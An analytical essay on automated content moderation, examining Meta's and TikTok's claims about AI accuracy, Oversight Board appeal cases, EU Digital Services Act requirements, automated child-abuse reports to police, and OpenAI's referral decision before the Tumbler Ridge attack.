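Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the rules and 100 don't. A system that finds 10% more violations removes 990 posts that break the rules. If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to the number of innocent posts removed, that number falls from 100 to 87. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, the share falls from 10% to 8.7%, and the system removes about 94 innocent posts. The model is more accurate than the reviewers in both cases. But software is cheap enough to check many more posts than people can. If it checked twice as many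 similar posts, it would wrongly remove about 174 or 188 of them, compared with the reviewers' 100.

Whether a model outperforms human reviewers also depends on which reviewers it is measured against. Meta says it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a demanding standard if the model has to outperform those reviewers. But if Meta treats their decisions as the correct answers, the model may only have outperformed less experienced reviewers who had a few seconds for each post.

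Results in some areas are much better than the average. For sexual solicitation, Meta reported in March that its AI caught twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no team had noticed before. Software probably does well at such tasks because the signs of a stolen account, such as a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, may each look harmless to a person. But if Meta measured both figures in the same way, a 60% fall in mistakes in one area and a fall of only 13% overall mean that the other areas together improved by less than 13%, and some may have got worse.

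For moderation as a whole, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that people produce on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. Meta divides its mistakes by the total number of items, just as the Western Australian police divided their false alerts by the total number of faces scanned. Out of 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million. The real number may be much lower, but readers can't tell from the percentage how many of the posts that Meta removes should have stayed up.

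### How a better average can hide more errors

Employees say that the software understands context worst in languages other than English. That is compatible with Meta's 13%, as another hypothetical example shows. Suppose that moderators decide on a million posts, nine tenths of them in language A, and make mistakes on 5% in both languages. A model then takes over:

| | Posts | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes |
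|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 900,000 | 45,000 (5%) | 36,000 (4%) |
| Language B | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 7,500 (7.5%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5%) | 43,500 (4.35%) |

Total mistakes fall by exactly 13%, but speakers of language B suffer 50% more. In a smaller language, the harm could be far worse without changing the overall figure. If only one post in a hundred were in language B, and the model made mistakes on 4% of the rest, it could get 39% of the language B posts wrong and still make 13% fewer mistakes overall.

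Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. Even a mediocre model may be an improvement where there were no reviewers before, particularly for people who receive threats in a language that nobody at Meta could read. But a system can cover a language without moderating it accurately, and users could end up worse off in languages where competent reviewers have lost their jobs. Error rates for each language would be needed to tell where moderation has improved and where it has worsened.

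A model's mistakes can also be more concentrated than those of a team of human reviewers. For example, ten slang phrases might look like threats but be friendly, and each might appear in 10,000 harmless posts. If one reviewer in five misunderstands each phrase, the team wrongly removes 2,000 posts per phrase, or 20,000 in total. A model that understands nine of the phrases but always gets the tenth wrong removes 10,000. It makes half as many mistakes, but it removes every post containing that phrase, so the mistakes all affect the people who use it, perhaps the young people of one city. A second check by the same model would probably repeat the mistake, while a second human reviewer would have a good chance of correcting the first reviewer's.

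Real reviewers are less independent than this, because they follow the same guidelines and often share a background. A model's answer can also vary with the rest of the post. Engineers can correct a model's repeated mistake everywhere as soon as someone notices it, but until then it can do a great deal of damage. In late 2025, a software bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period. Meta doesn't attribute the bug to a language model, but no group of moderators would all have started making the same mistake at the same moment.

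### What employees and users report

In November 2026, several Meta employees anonymously told the Guardian that the change had gone badly. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), they said some moderation teams had shrunk to half or a third of their former size, and the software often removed posts that should have stayed up. One called the process a mess and described trying to contact teams about a problem and finding that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who can help.

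These employees can see things that outsiders can't, but they may be worried about their own jobs, and none of them gave an error rate. Someone who handles complaints sees the software's mistakes but not the posts it judged correctly. Their account of the staffing is stronger evidence than their account of the software, since they would know whether a team they used to call still existed. Meta replied that users can appeal and that claims of politically motivated enforcement are baseless.

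Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026, according to Infobae. Of these, 514 occurred on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate rose almost fivefold. This doesn't necessarily mean that Meta's moderation became five times worse, because more people may have heard of the group and reported their cases. An incident also isn't necessarily a mistake, and AI wasn't necessarily responsible for it. Repro Uncensored and several LGBTQ+ organisations are also suing Meta, according to GCN's *Digital rights groups and queer organisations take legal action against Meta*. One of their demands is that Meta block an account only after a person has established that its content breaks the rules.

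In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, and later apologised. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that critics accuse the company of censorship because its suspensions often affect queer and progressive accounts. The apology suggests that the suspension was a mistake, but it doesn't show whether software or a person made it.

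Similar complaints predate Meta's language models. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes a study of 3,520 restrictions that users reported to the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh between 2021 and 2025, only 32.5% of which involved an identifiable violation. The reason Meta gave most often was its policy against supporting dangerous organisations, which accounted for 71% of the cases involving journalists. Because people who felt wronged chose to report these cases, the sample can't be used to estimate how often Meta makes mistakes. It does suggest that human reviewers and older classifiers were already confusing reporting on an armed group with supporting it. A language model might handle that distinction better, or it might have learned the same confusion from their decisions.

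### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has also been replacing moderators with software. In October 2024, when it planned large cuts in Britain, it told TBIJ (2024), a non-profit newsroom, that automated technology removed 80% of the content that broke its rules. In August 2025 it announced further cuts, which put several hundred British jobs at risk and also affected South and Southeast Asia, according to The Express Tribune's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025). By then, Verdict was reporting an automated share of 85%. More than 400 trust and safety staff left the London office that year, GMX reports. In July 2026, TikTok announced about 300 job cuts in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large redundancies.

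The rise from 80% to 85% doesn't show that the software improved. If software removes 80 posts and people remove 20, the automated share is 80%. If the company then dismisses some of its moderators and the rest find only 14, the share rises to 85%, although the software removes no more posts than before and six more harmful posts remain online. The percentage also doesn't include posts that TikTok removed by mistake.

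Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British Parliament's science and technology committee, warned that the London cuts posed a "real risk to the lives of TikTok users". John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union called the AI hastily developed and immature. TikTok says it is making its safety teams more flexible and will create hundreds of specialist jobs in Dublin. None of them has published how many harmful posts stayed up before and after the cuts, which would decide the argument.

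Helping to train the software doesn't seem to protect workers' jobs either. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Dublin cuts threaten staff who label data for TikTok's AI. The redundancy agreement offers a month's pay for each year of service plus one more month, but employees who accept must give up any claim against the company. Employers often ask for such waivers, but this one could matter to moderators whose psychological injuries become clear only after they leave.

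### The case for replacing moderators

The best argument for replacing human moderators is the harm the work does to them. According to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, moderators for the big platforms have reported seeing beheadings, cannibalism, people being skinned alive and the sexual abuse of children. Users can scroll past a disturbing video, but a former Facebook moderator said moderators have to watch to the end to determine exactly where it breaks a rule. At one contractor, 140 former moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. At another, some became addicted to graphic content or adopted extreme views from the posts they read every day.

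These cases don't show how common such injuries are among all moderators, but 140 severe diagnoses at one company would be a scandal in almost any other industry. Employers have tried less drastic remedies. Meta agreed to provide counselling as part of an American settlement in 2020, and it lets reviewers blur images or remove the colour, though a recent Australian study casts doubt on whether this helps. Meta removed more than 20 million posts in one quarter of 2025 under its policy on violent and graphic content alone. If software can judge most of these as well as a person can, it is hard to justify making people view them.

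Human review was also always less reliable than its defenders sometimes imply. A tired moderator who has a few seconds for each post and understands the language poorly is a weak safeguard. Software doesn't get tired, and it can find a scam or a threat before the victim sees it. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI because people can do only so much, but that the systems still need human checks.

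Replacing moderators with language models doesn't entirely end human exposure to harmful material, because people still have to label examples for the models. Companies have often given this work to contractors in poorer countries. One person who tested the safety of Meta's AI described spending days pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile. Still, a few thousand labelled videos can train a model to judge millions of others, so the total harm should fall. The companies could use a small part of what they save to look after the people who still do this work and to treat those it has already injured.

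### The case for keeping them

Opponents can accept all of this for beheading videos and still object to replacing the people who judge satire, political slogans or war news. Those posts usually do less harm to moderators, and their meaning depends more on context. Repetitive graphic material is therefore Meta's best example, but it doesn't justify automating half the queue.

A more serious problem is that the software needs human decisions to stay accurate. YouTube said in 2020 that it needed human review to train and check its systems. Meta trained its models on reviewers' decisions in appeals. Slang and politics keep changing, and a company that dismisses most of its reviewers will have fewer new decisions to train its models on. Meta plans, however, to strengthen a team of specialists, which could be enough if the team is large and knows the languages concerned.

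Meta's measurements of harmful content may also become less accurate. Meta estimates how much of this content people see by having reviewers label a sample of posts. When it improved the reviewers' training in late 2025, the estimate for nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, so the result depends noticeably on who does the labelling. Meta now plans to use AI for this labelling too. If similar models remove posts and label the sample, they will probably misclassify the same phrases, and Meta will count those errors as correct decisions.

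Meta answers that experts oversee the system as a whole. But in 2025 NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews for new products and features, including changes to how people can share content. Product teams would usually get an instant decision after filling in a questionnaire, and would choose whether to request a human review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most engineers aren't privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize such risks. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them. If the documents reflect current practice, fewer people now check individual posts or changes to the system that moderates them.

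Meta could keep enough moderators to measure its models' errors for much less than it would cost to keep them all. For each language, fluent reviewers could judge a random sample of 2,000 posts without seeing what the models had decided. If the true error rate were 7.5%, as in the hypothetical language B, the sample would normally give an estimate between about 6% and 9%, precise enough to distinguish it from 5%. A hundred languages would require 200,000 reviews. Meta may already do something similar, but unless it publishes the results, users can't know whether they belong to the majority for whom moderation has improved.

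## Appeals against automated moderation

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police. The cartoon showed three officers with raised batons beating a figure on the ground, and carried the motto "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translates as "Baton and Kick". Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the post, although it had only three views and nobody had reported it.

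When software removes posts without a moderator's approval, an appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case. Hundreds of people appealed against the removal of one cartoon and nearly all of them won, but nobody changed the software's instructions.

### The cartoon in the image bank

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the wrongful removal of a cartoon to an error in one of Meta's image banks. The Board is a group of outside experts that Meta set up to review its moderation, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta's banks store hashes of known images, and its software can remove any post that matches one. Someone had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. The Board blames a single reviewer, but Meta also told it that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, so either two people misjudged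 the cartoon or the safeguard failed.

Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (98%) succeeded. Meta rejected the appeal in the case that later reached the Board, upholding the removal under a different rule, which bans inciting violence. It later conceded that both decisions were wrong.

Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. When a moderator wrongly removes a single post, restoring it corrects the whole mistake. Here, the software could keep removing copies however many users won their appeals, because the cartoon was still in the bank. The successful appeals triggered an alert that Meta had set up to warn its engineers of this problem, but the cartoon was still there a month later, when the Board took the case. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the resulting penalties only after that. It did not allow the Board to publish the number of posts removed.

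Meta said in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that more of its banks would get an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops the software from acting on an image after a few successful appeals so that someone can review it again. If the threshold had been ten appeals with at least half successful, the cartoon would have triggered it very early. But the software can also search old posts, and it may remove most copies before the first appeal succeeds. People who never appeal get their posts back only if Meta also reverses the earlier removals.

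Meta refused to publish how often its banks include images that don't break its rules. It argued that the figures would be misleading because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a fair point about some errors, but in the Colombian case the later step was the appeal, which did not correct the bank.

### Appeals that no person reviews

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) says that automated systems now make most moderation decisions, and describes a case in which one also decided the appeal. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove posts from Israel and Gaza. The classifiers removed a video about a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The user appealed, and Meta's system rejected the appeal based on a classifier score, without human review.

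People who report a post as harmful can also appeal if Meta leaves it up. In 2024, the Oversight Board decided a case about an explicit AI-generated image of an Indian public figure. A user had reported the image, but Meta's system closed the report because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours. The user appealed, and the system automatically closed the appeal too, so the image stayed online without anyone having reviewed it.

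The same thing happened in a case the Oversight Board decided on 17 September 2026. Someone had altered a television interview with a young health campaign volunteer so that she appeared to give advice on staying in shape while eating junk food, and commenters mocked her weight and hijab. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* reports that Meta automatically closed both a user's report and the appeal. The Board's *Board to Analyze AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* adds that Meta's system had not prioritised either for human review.

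A reviewer might not have helped her, however. When the Board brought the video to Meta's attention, the company examined it and found no violation. Its rule on manipulated images covered changes to a person's appearance, not invented behaviour, and required the victim to report the post herself. The Board overruled Meta, which promised to comply within seven days (Meta, *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner*, 2026).

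The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, published the same day, concerns a fake video of a Scottish councillor. She and another person reported the post and both appealed, but no human reviewed it. When Meta did review it, the company again found no violation, and a majority of the Board disagreed. In both cases, Meta needed a person to look at the video and someone outside the company to question how it read its own rules.

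### Account bans

Mistakenly banning an account can do much more harm than mistakenly removing a post, because the user may lose contacts, photographs and customers. During a wave of bans in 2025, many Instagram and Facebook users said Meta had banned them by mistake. According to TechCrunch's *Meta's oversight board says account bans lack due process, transparency*, automated accusations of child sexual exploitation were common, and some users sued. Richard Pauwels, a retired firefighter who was building a wellness brand, said Meta had banned his personal account without identifying an offending post or having a person review the case.

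The Board received more than 750 public comments for its first case on a permanent ban, which it decided on 4 June 2026. Many came from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child abuse material. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Comments from people with a grievance can't show what share of all bans are wrong, but they raise the question of whether anyone read the appeals.

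Users can't appeal a ban to the Oversight Board, so the Board depended on Meta to refer one, and Meta chose a ban that was fairly easy to defend. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban because the pictures were credible threats of serious violence.

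It criticised Meta mainly for taking too long to review the threats. Meta examined the posts together only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew, an option that a victim without contacts at the company would not have had. The employees' first request led Meta to remove a sexual insult, and Meta identified the threats only in a second review.

Meta had already restricted the account ten times for other violations, including seven times for 30 days. But these restrictions only stopped the user from broadcasting live, so he could still post pictures. Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules, which leaves a large gap between a ban on live video and the permanent loss of an account. Meta's public explanations were also inconsistent about when a user could face a 30-day restriction on posting, with one page giving the threshold as five strikes and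 another as ten.

The Board concluded that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the decision through the same automated process again. It wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing and to know what part automation played. It also wants companies to prioritise human review in "edge cases", particularly where one violation is enough for a permanent ban.

These proposals are guiding principles for the industry, not formal recommendations. Meta must respond to a formal recommendation within 60 days but doesn't have to accept it. The Board treated the case as a pilot and expects to issue formal recommendations in later cases about accounts.

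I doubt that prioritizing only edge cases would protect the people with the best reason to appeal. If a stranger takes over an account and posts abuse material, the software may identify the material correctly and with high confidence, but the appeal depends on who posted it, which the picture can't show. A person should hear every appeal against a ban for a single violation, including those where the software's confidence is high. Meta has said that people make the final decisions on appeals against the loss of an account. That is hard to reconcile with users' appeals being rejected within moments, unless those users had a further appeal they didn't know about.

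### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act allows software to make the first decision but requires human involvement if the user complains. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must give a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts something. In the statement, the company must disclose whether it used automation to find the content or make the decision.

Article 20 requires online platforms, except small companies, to offer a free internal complaints system for at least six months after a decision. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making them solely by automated means. Handling an EU user's appeal the way the one in the Al-Shifa case was handled would break this rule. The rule sets no minimum time for human review, so a platform might try to satisfy it with a very quick look. But Article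 20 also requires platforms to handle complaints diligently, which would be a reason to object.

Article 21 lets users who are still dissatisfied take their dispute to a certified body outside the company. Platforms must cooperate with this body in good faith, but they don't have to follow its decision. It therefore has less power over an individual case than the Oversight Board, but it can hear disputes about suspended accounts, which users can't take to the Board.

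Outside review also depends on what the platform provides. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, published figures for April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content the Centre needed for an independent review, so an impartial reviewer may be unable to see what a user is accused of posting.

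Platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database, an arrangement that Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) call "automated transparency". In early September 2026, the European Commission reported about 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days. Platforms described 43% of the decisions, or about nine million a day, as fully automated.

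This percentage is a poor measure of automation on social media. According to the blogger Maynard, Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of all statements, nearly all of them about product listings. The overall percentage might barely change even if Facebook automated every decision. The database also covers only restrictions, so it doesn't record reports that a platform closed without acting, like the one about the health campaigner.

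### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

Dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved in one period, after reviewing more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 65% of the removals it examined under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services. Wronged users are more likely to appeal than spammers, as was the case with YouTube's removals in 2020, so neither figure means that platforms get more than half of all their decisions wrong.

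The example below shows how little the overturn rate alone can reveal. It assumes that reviewers judge every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |

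If platform B makes ten times as many mistakes as platform A, but only one in 40 of its wronged users appeals, compared with a quarter on platform A, both platforms would publish the same number of appeals and the same overturn rate. Perhaps platform B hides its appeal form, or its users have learned that complaining is pointless.

Successful appeals put the minimum error rate at 0.5% of removals on both platforms. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). At the database's recent rate, two years would produce about 15 billion statements, so the reversals would be roughly 0.3% of the total. This comparison is rough because the volume changes over time, but the result is far below 52%. The true error rate could be well above 0.3%, because many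 people never appeal.

A low overturn rate doesn't necessarily mean that a platform's original decisions were right. If the platform uses the same classifier to decide appeals, almost none will succeed, and the classifier will look nearly perfect. The rate can also overstate errors. When a platform doesn't provide the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default, which counts against the platform even though this doesn't show that the original decision was wrong.

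In the Colombian case, the 98% success rate was much more informative because all the appeals were about the same image. Reviewers looked at one cartoon 215 times and almost always found it harmless, so it hardly matters which users chose to appeal. Meta can use such appeals to find a repeated mistake, but not to estimate how many mistakes it makes overall.

### When an appeal comes too late

For most posts, it makes sense to wait for an appeal before having a person review the decision. Spending 30 seconds on each of the nine million automated decisions recorded in the EU database every day would require about 9,500 people working eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. Many of those decisions concern shopping listings that nobody wants to dispute.

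An appeal can also provide information that the moderator didn't have. At the Board's suggestion, Meta lets users explain why it has misunderstood their post. In February 2024, it received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten of the users added an explanation. Of these, a third said they had been joking and a fifth that they wanted to raise awareness. Some were surely making excuses, but a reviewer can at least reread the post with the explanation in mind.

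The delay matters more when a post is urgent. A month offline did little harm to an old cartoon with three views, but it could make footage of a current military strike almost useless as news. The journalist pictured with a bullseye over her face needed someone to review the threats quickly, and an appeal by the man who posted them would not have helped her.

Platforms can have people review posts before they are removed in areas where the software is known to be weak. Meta's nudity classifier once removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer, even though it included the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. After the Board took up the case, Meta improved how its software recognised such posts. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent about 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically.

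Meta could handle permanent bans for a single violation in a similar way. If the software finds what looks like child abuse material or a death threat, it could suspend the account immediately, and a person could then decide whether to ban it permanently. Instagram would first have to introduce temporary suspensions.

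## Automated reports from platforms to the police

Federal law requires an American platform that finds apparent child abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes the reports on to the police. A platform's mistake can therefore lead to a criminal investigation of a user. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies.

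### From an upload to an investigator

The company's software flags a picture, video or conversation. An employee may look at it, but companies also send reports that no employee has viewed. A good report contains the file, the user's details and some clue to where the user or the child is.

NCMEC's systems recognise files that its analysts have already labelled, so the analysts can concentrate on new ones. The analysts note the type of abuse and the child's approximate age, and NCMEC makes the report available to the police in the relevant area. Over three quarters of the 2025 reports concerned uploads from outside the United States. American cases usually go to a regional task force on internet crimes against children, where an investigator decides whether to pursue them.

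In 2025 NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger, about one in every 400 reports. Finding these cases quickly is as much a part of human reviewers' work as rejecting false reports.

### Known images and new ones

Companies find copies of known files by matching hashes, as they do with terrorist videos. NCMEC's analysts review a picture or video at least three times before adding it to the list they share with companies. A matching file is therefore almost certainly a copy of something people have already judged, but the match doesn't show that the user knowingly kept it. Matching also saves a lot of work, since more than half of the images companies reported in 2025 were duplicates.

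Hash lists match only known images, so companies use classifiers to look for new ones, which may show a child who is still in danger. Classifiers have a much harder task, because a photograph of a naked toddler may be evidence of a crime, a family's bath-time snapshot or a picture for a doctor. The difference often depends on who took it, why, and who received it.

The meaning of a conversation also depends on context. Reports of adults enticing children online rose by 158% in 2025, partly because a 2024 law required companies to report this enticement.

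### A photograph for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the press calls Mark, photographed his toddler's groin because of an infection. His wife sent the pictures to the child's medical provider, and a doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days after taking the pictures, Mark learned that Google had disabled his account for "harmful content", according to Gizmodo. He appealed and lost. Google had also reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). He learned of the police investigation only ten months later.

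The people who judged the case had very different information:

| Who | What they had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's classifier | The photographs | Flagged them as possible abuse |
| Google's employees | The flagged photograph and Mark's whole photo collection | Account stayed closed |
| San Francisco police | His searches, location history, messages, documents, photographs and videos | No crime |
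| Google, after the police decision | The police finding as well | Account stayed closed |

The employees' review, which the EFF describes, was more than a glance, but even a complete photo collection doesn't record why a parent took a particular picture. The police could look for the reason in Mark's messages and searches, which Newser's *Google Deletes Dad's Account Over Medical Photos of Son* lists among the material Google handed over. Clearing him required a search far more intrusive than the one that led to the accusation.

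PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid* quotes a Google spokesperson who said the company follows US law in defining child sexual abuse material. Google isn't bound by a police decision, and it has good reason not to return a picture it still believes is illegal. But it could have restored the account without the picture. Instead, Mark lost years of files and his phone service over a photo the police had found to be innocent.

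Houston police cleared another father in a similar case. Two mistakes are too few to estimate an error rate. In 2021 Google made more than 600,000 reports and disabled over 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If only one closure in a hundred was wrong, about 2,700 people would have lost their accounts by mistake.

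### When police need a warrant

In the United States, whether the police may open a file without a warrant can also depend on whether a company employee has already looked at it. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant to search private files, but it doesn't apply to searches that companies make on their own initiative. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021) explains that police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant if they go no further than the private party did.

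In United States v. Wilson, Google's software matched attachments to Wilson's emails with pictures that its employees had classified as child abuse material. Justia's *United States v. Wilson, No. 18-50440 (9th Cir. 2021)* (2021) records that nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments before an officer in San Diego viewed them without a warrant. The trial court allowed this because it considered the files virtually certain to be identical to the ones Google's staff had seen.

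The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and threw out the conviction because the officer was the first person to open Wilson's files and learned more from them than the match had revealed. Wilson's lawyer said in Bloomberg Law's *Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy* that a picture conveys far more than a hash match.

Two other appeals courts had already taken a different view. The Fifth Circuit, in United States v. Reddick (2018), and the Sixth Circuit, in United States v. Miller (2020), allowed officers to open matched files without a warrant. They reasoned that a reliable match leaves the officer with little to do but confirm it.

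The Second Circuit came closer to the Ninth in United States v. Maher (2024). In a passage reproduced in Hall Approved's *United States v. Maher*, the judges say that Google's employees had viewed an earlier copy of the picture but never Maher's file, in which he had his own right to privacy. They also say that the match may well have given police enough grounds for a warrant. In United States v. Holmes, another Ninth Circuit case, prosecutors conceded that a similar search was unlawful. According to the Daily Journal, they argued for admitting the evidence anyway, because the police had acted in good faith or would have discovered it lawfully.

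These courts disagree more about privacy than about accuracy. A company learns little when an employee opens a matched file, but in the western states this can allow the police to view the file without a warrant. When a classifier flags a file, human review also matters for accuracy, because nobody may have seen the picture before. The reasoning in Reddick and Miller would be hard to extend to such a file, since it relies on someone having already judged an identical one.

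A warrant can take days or weeks, and evidence may disappear in the meantime, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*. Companies could avoid the delay by having an employee open every file, but that would expose moderators to the material that automation is supposed to spare them. Meta has promised that people will keep deciding on legally required reports to the police, which will help only if those people view the files.

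### Tips that investigators can't use

Reports generated by software also often lack the details that investigators need to get a warrant. This can leave the police unable to open a reported file, because they need a warrant to do so and cannot get one without knowing more about the file.

Sergeant Benjamin Zwiebel, of New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children, testified on 12 February 2026 that Meta was unhelpful in addressing cybercrime, according to Hughes (2026) in *Meta not helpful on cybercrimes, New Mexico justice official says*.

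Meta defends its record in *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026). It says it reports material to NCMEC as the law requires, and that a team including former FBI investigators traces networks of offenders by hand. It has also added language models to look for advertisements that seem harmless but appear to lead people to illegal material elsewhere. These measures may well catch more offenders, but they could also produce more reports, and a report of a harmless-looking advertisement is of little use to police unless it explains where the advertisement leads.

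NCMEC's figures suggest that missing locations aren't the main problem with Meta's tips. In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports lacked enough information to determine where the offence had happened. NCMEC names twelve companies that left out this information in more than half of their reports, and Meta isn't one of them. However, a tip that identifies the right city can still contain no evidence of a crime for an investigator to use.

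Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material in data for training AI, but none included information about offenders or victims that police could act on. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children says the division's reports have improved significantly in 2026, as have those of Grindr and X.AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Senator Charles Grassley wrote to technology companies about poor reports, saying some hadn't supplied the data needed to protect children and prosecute suspects.

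A company that has to report what it finds may prefer to send a doubtful case and let someone else assess it. This can harm the person accused. It can also harm children in danger, because time spent on useless tips leaves investigators less time to help them.

### OpenAI's decision before the Tumbler Ridge attack

Companies have more freedom to decide when to report threats of violence to the police. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, explains in a letter to Canada's AI minister how the company handled the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

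Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold at the time.

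On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, it found that she had used a second ChatGPT account.

Several people took the time to consider this case and argue about it, but they had only some of the relevant information. The police knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*. OpenAI probably knew none of this, and the police didn't know about the chats. A referral would have given the police both sets of information, though nobody can say whether officers would then have prevented the attack.

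It is also unclear how specific the chats were. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous mall, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. A named target makes a threat more credible, but someone fantasizing could also name a famous place. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered the release of the logs with limited redactions on 3 December 2026. The release should let outsiders assess the evidence the reviewers had.

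OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will make a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. In the letter, OpenAI also promises a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

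O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", but OpenAI didn't answer when Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). If the criteria changed before the attack, the company could have used them to recheck accounts it had already banned. In March, the minister asked for a review of the past year's flagged messages (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Any company that lowers its threshold has reason to recheck the cases that fell just short of the old one, so this criticism doesn't rely on hindsight.

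### How many people to report

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). If both figures count the same kind of case, the annual rate has risen at least 25-fold.

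In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's investigators argued for many more referrals to the police. Its lawyers wanted to protect users' privacy, and the company warned that unannounced police visits could distress young people and their families. The families now suing OpenAI allege that it kept quiet to protect its reputation and its planned stock market listing. The courts have not yet ruled on this allegation, and even if it is true, the privacy argument deserves an answer.

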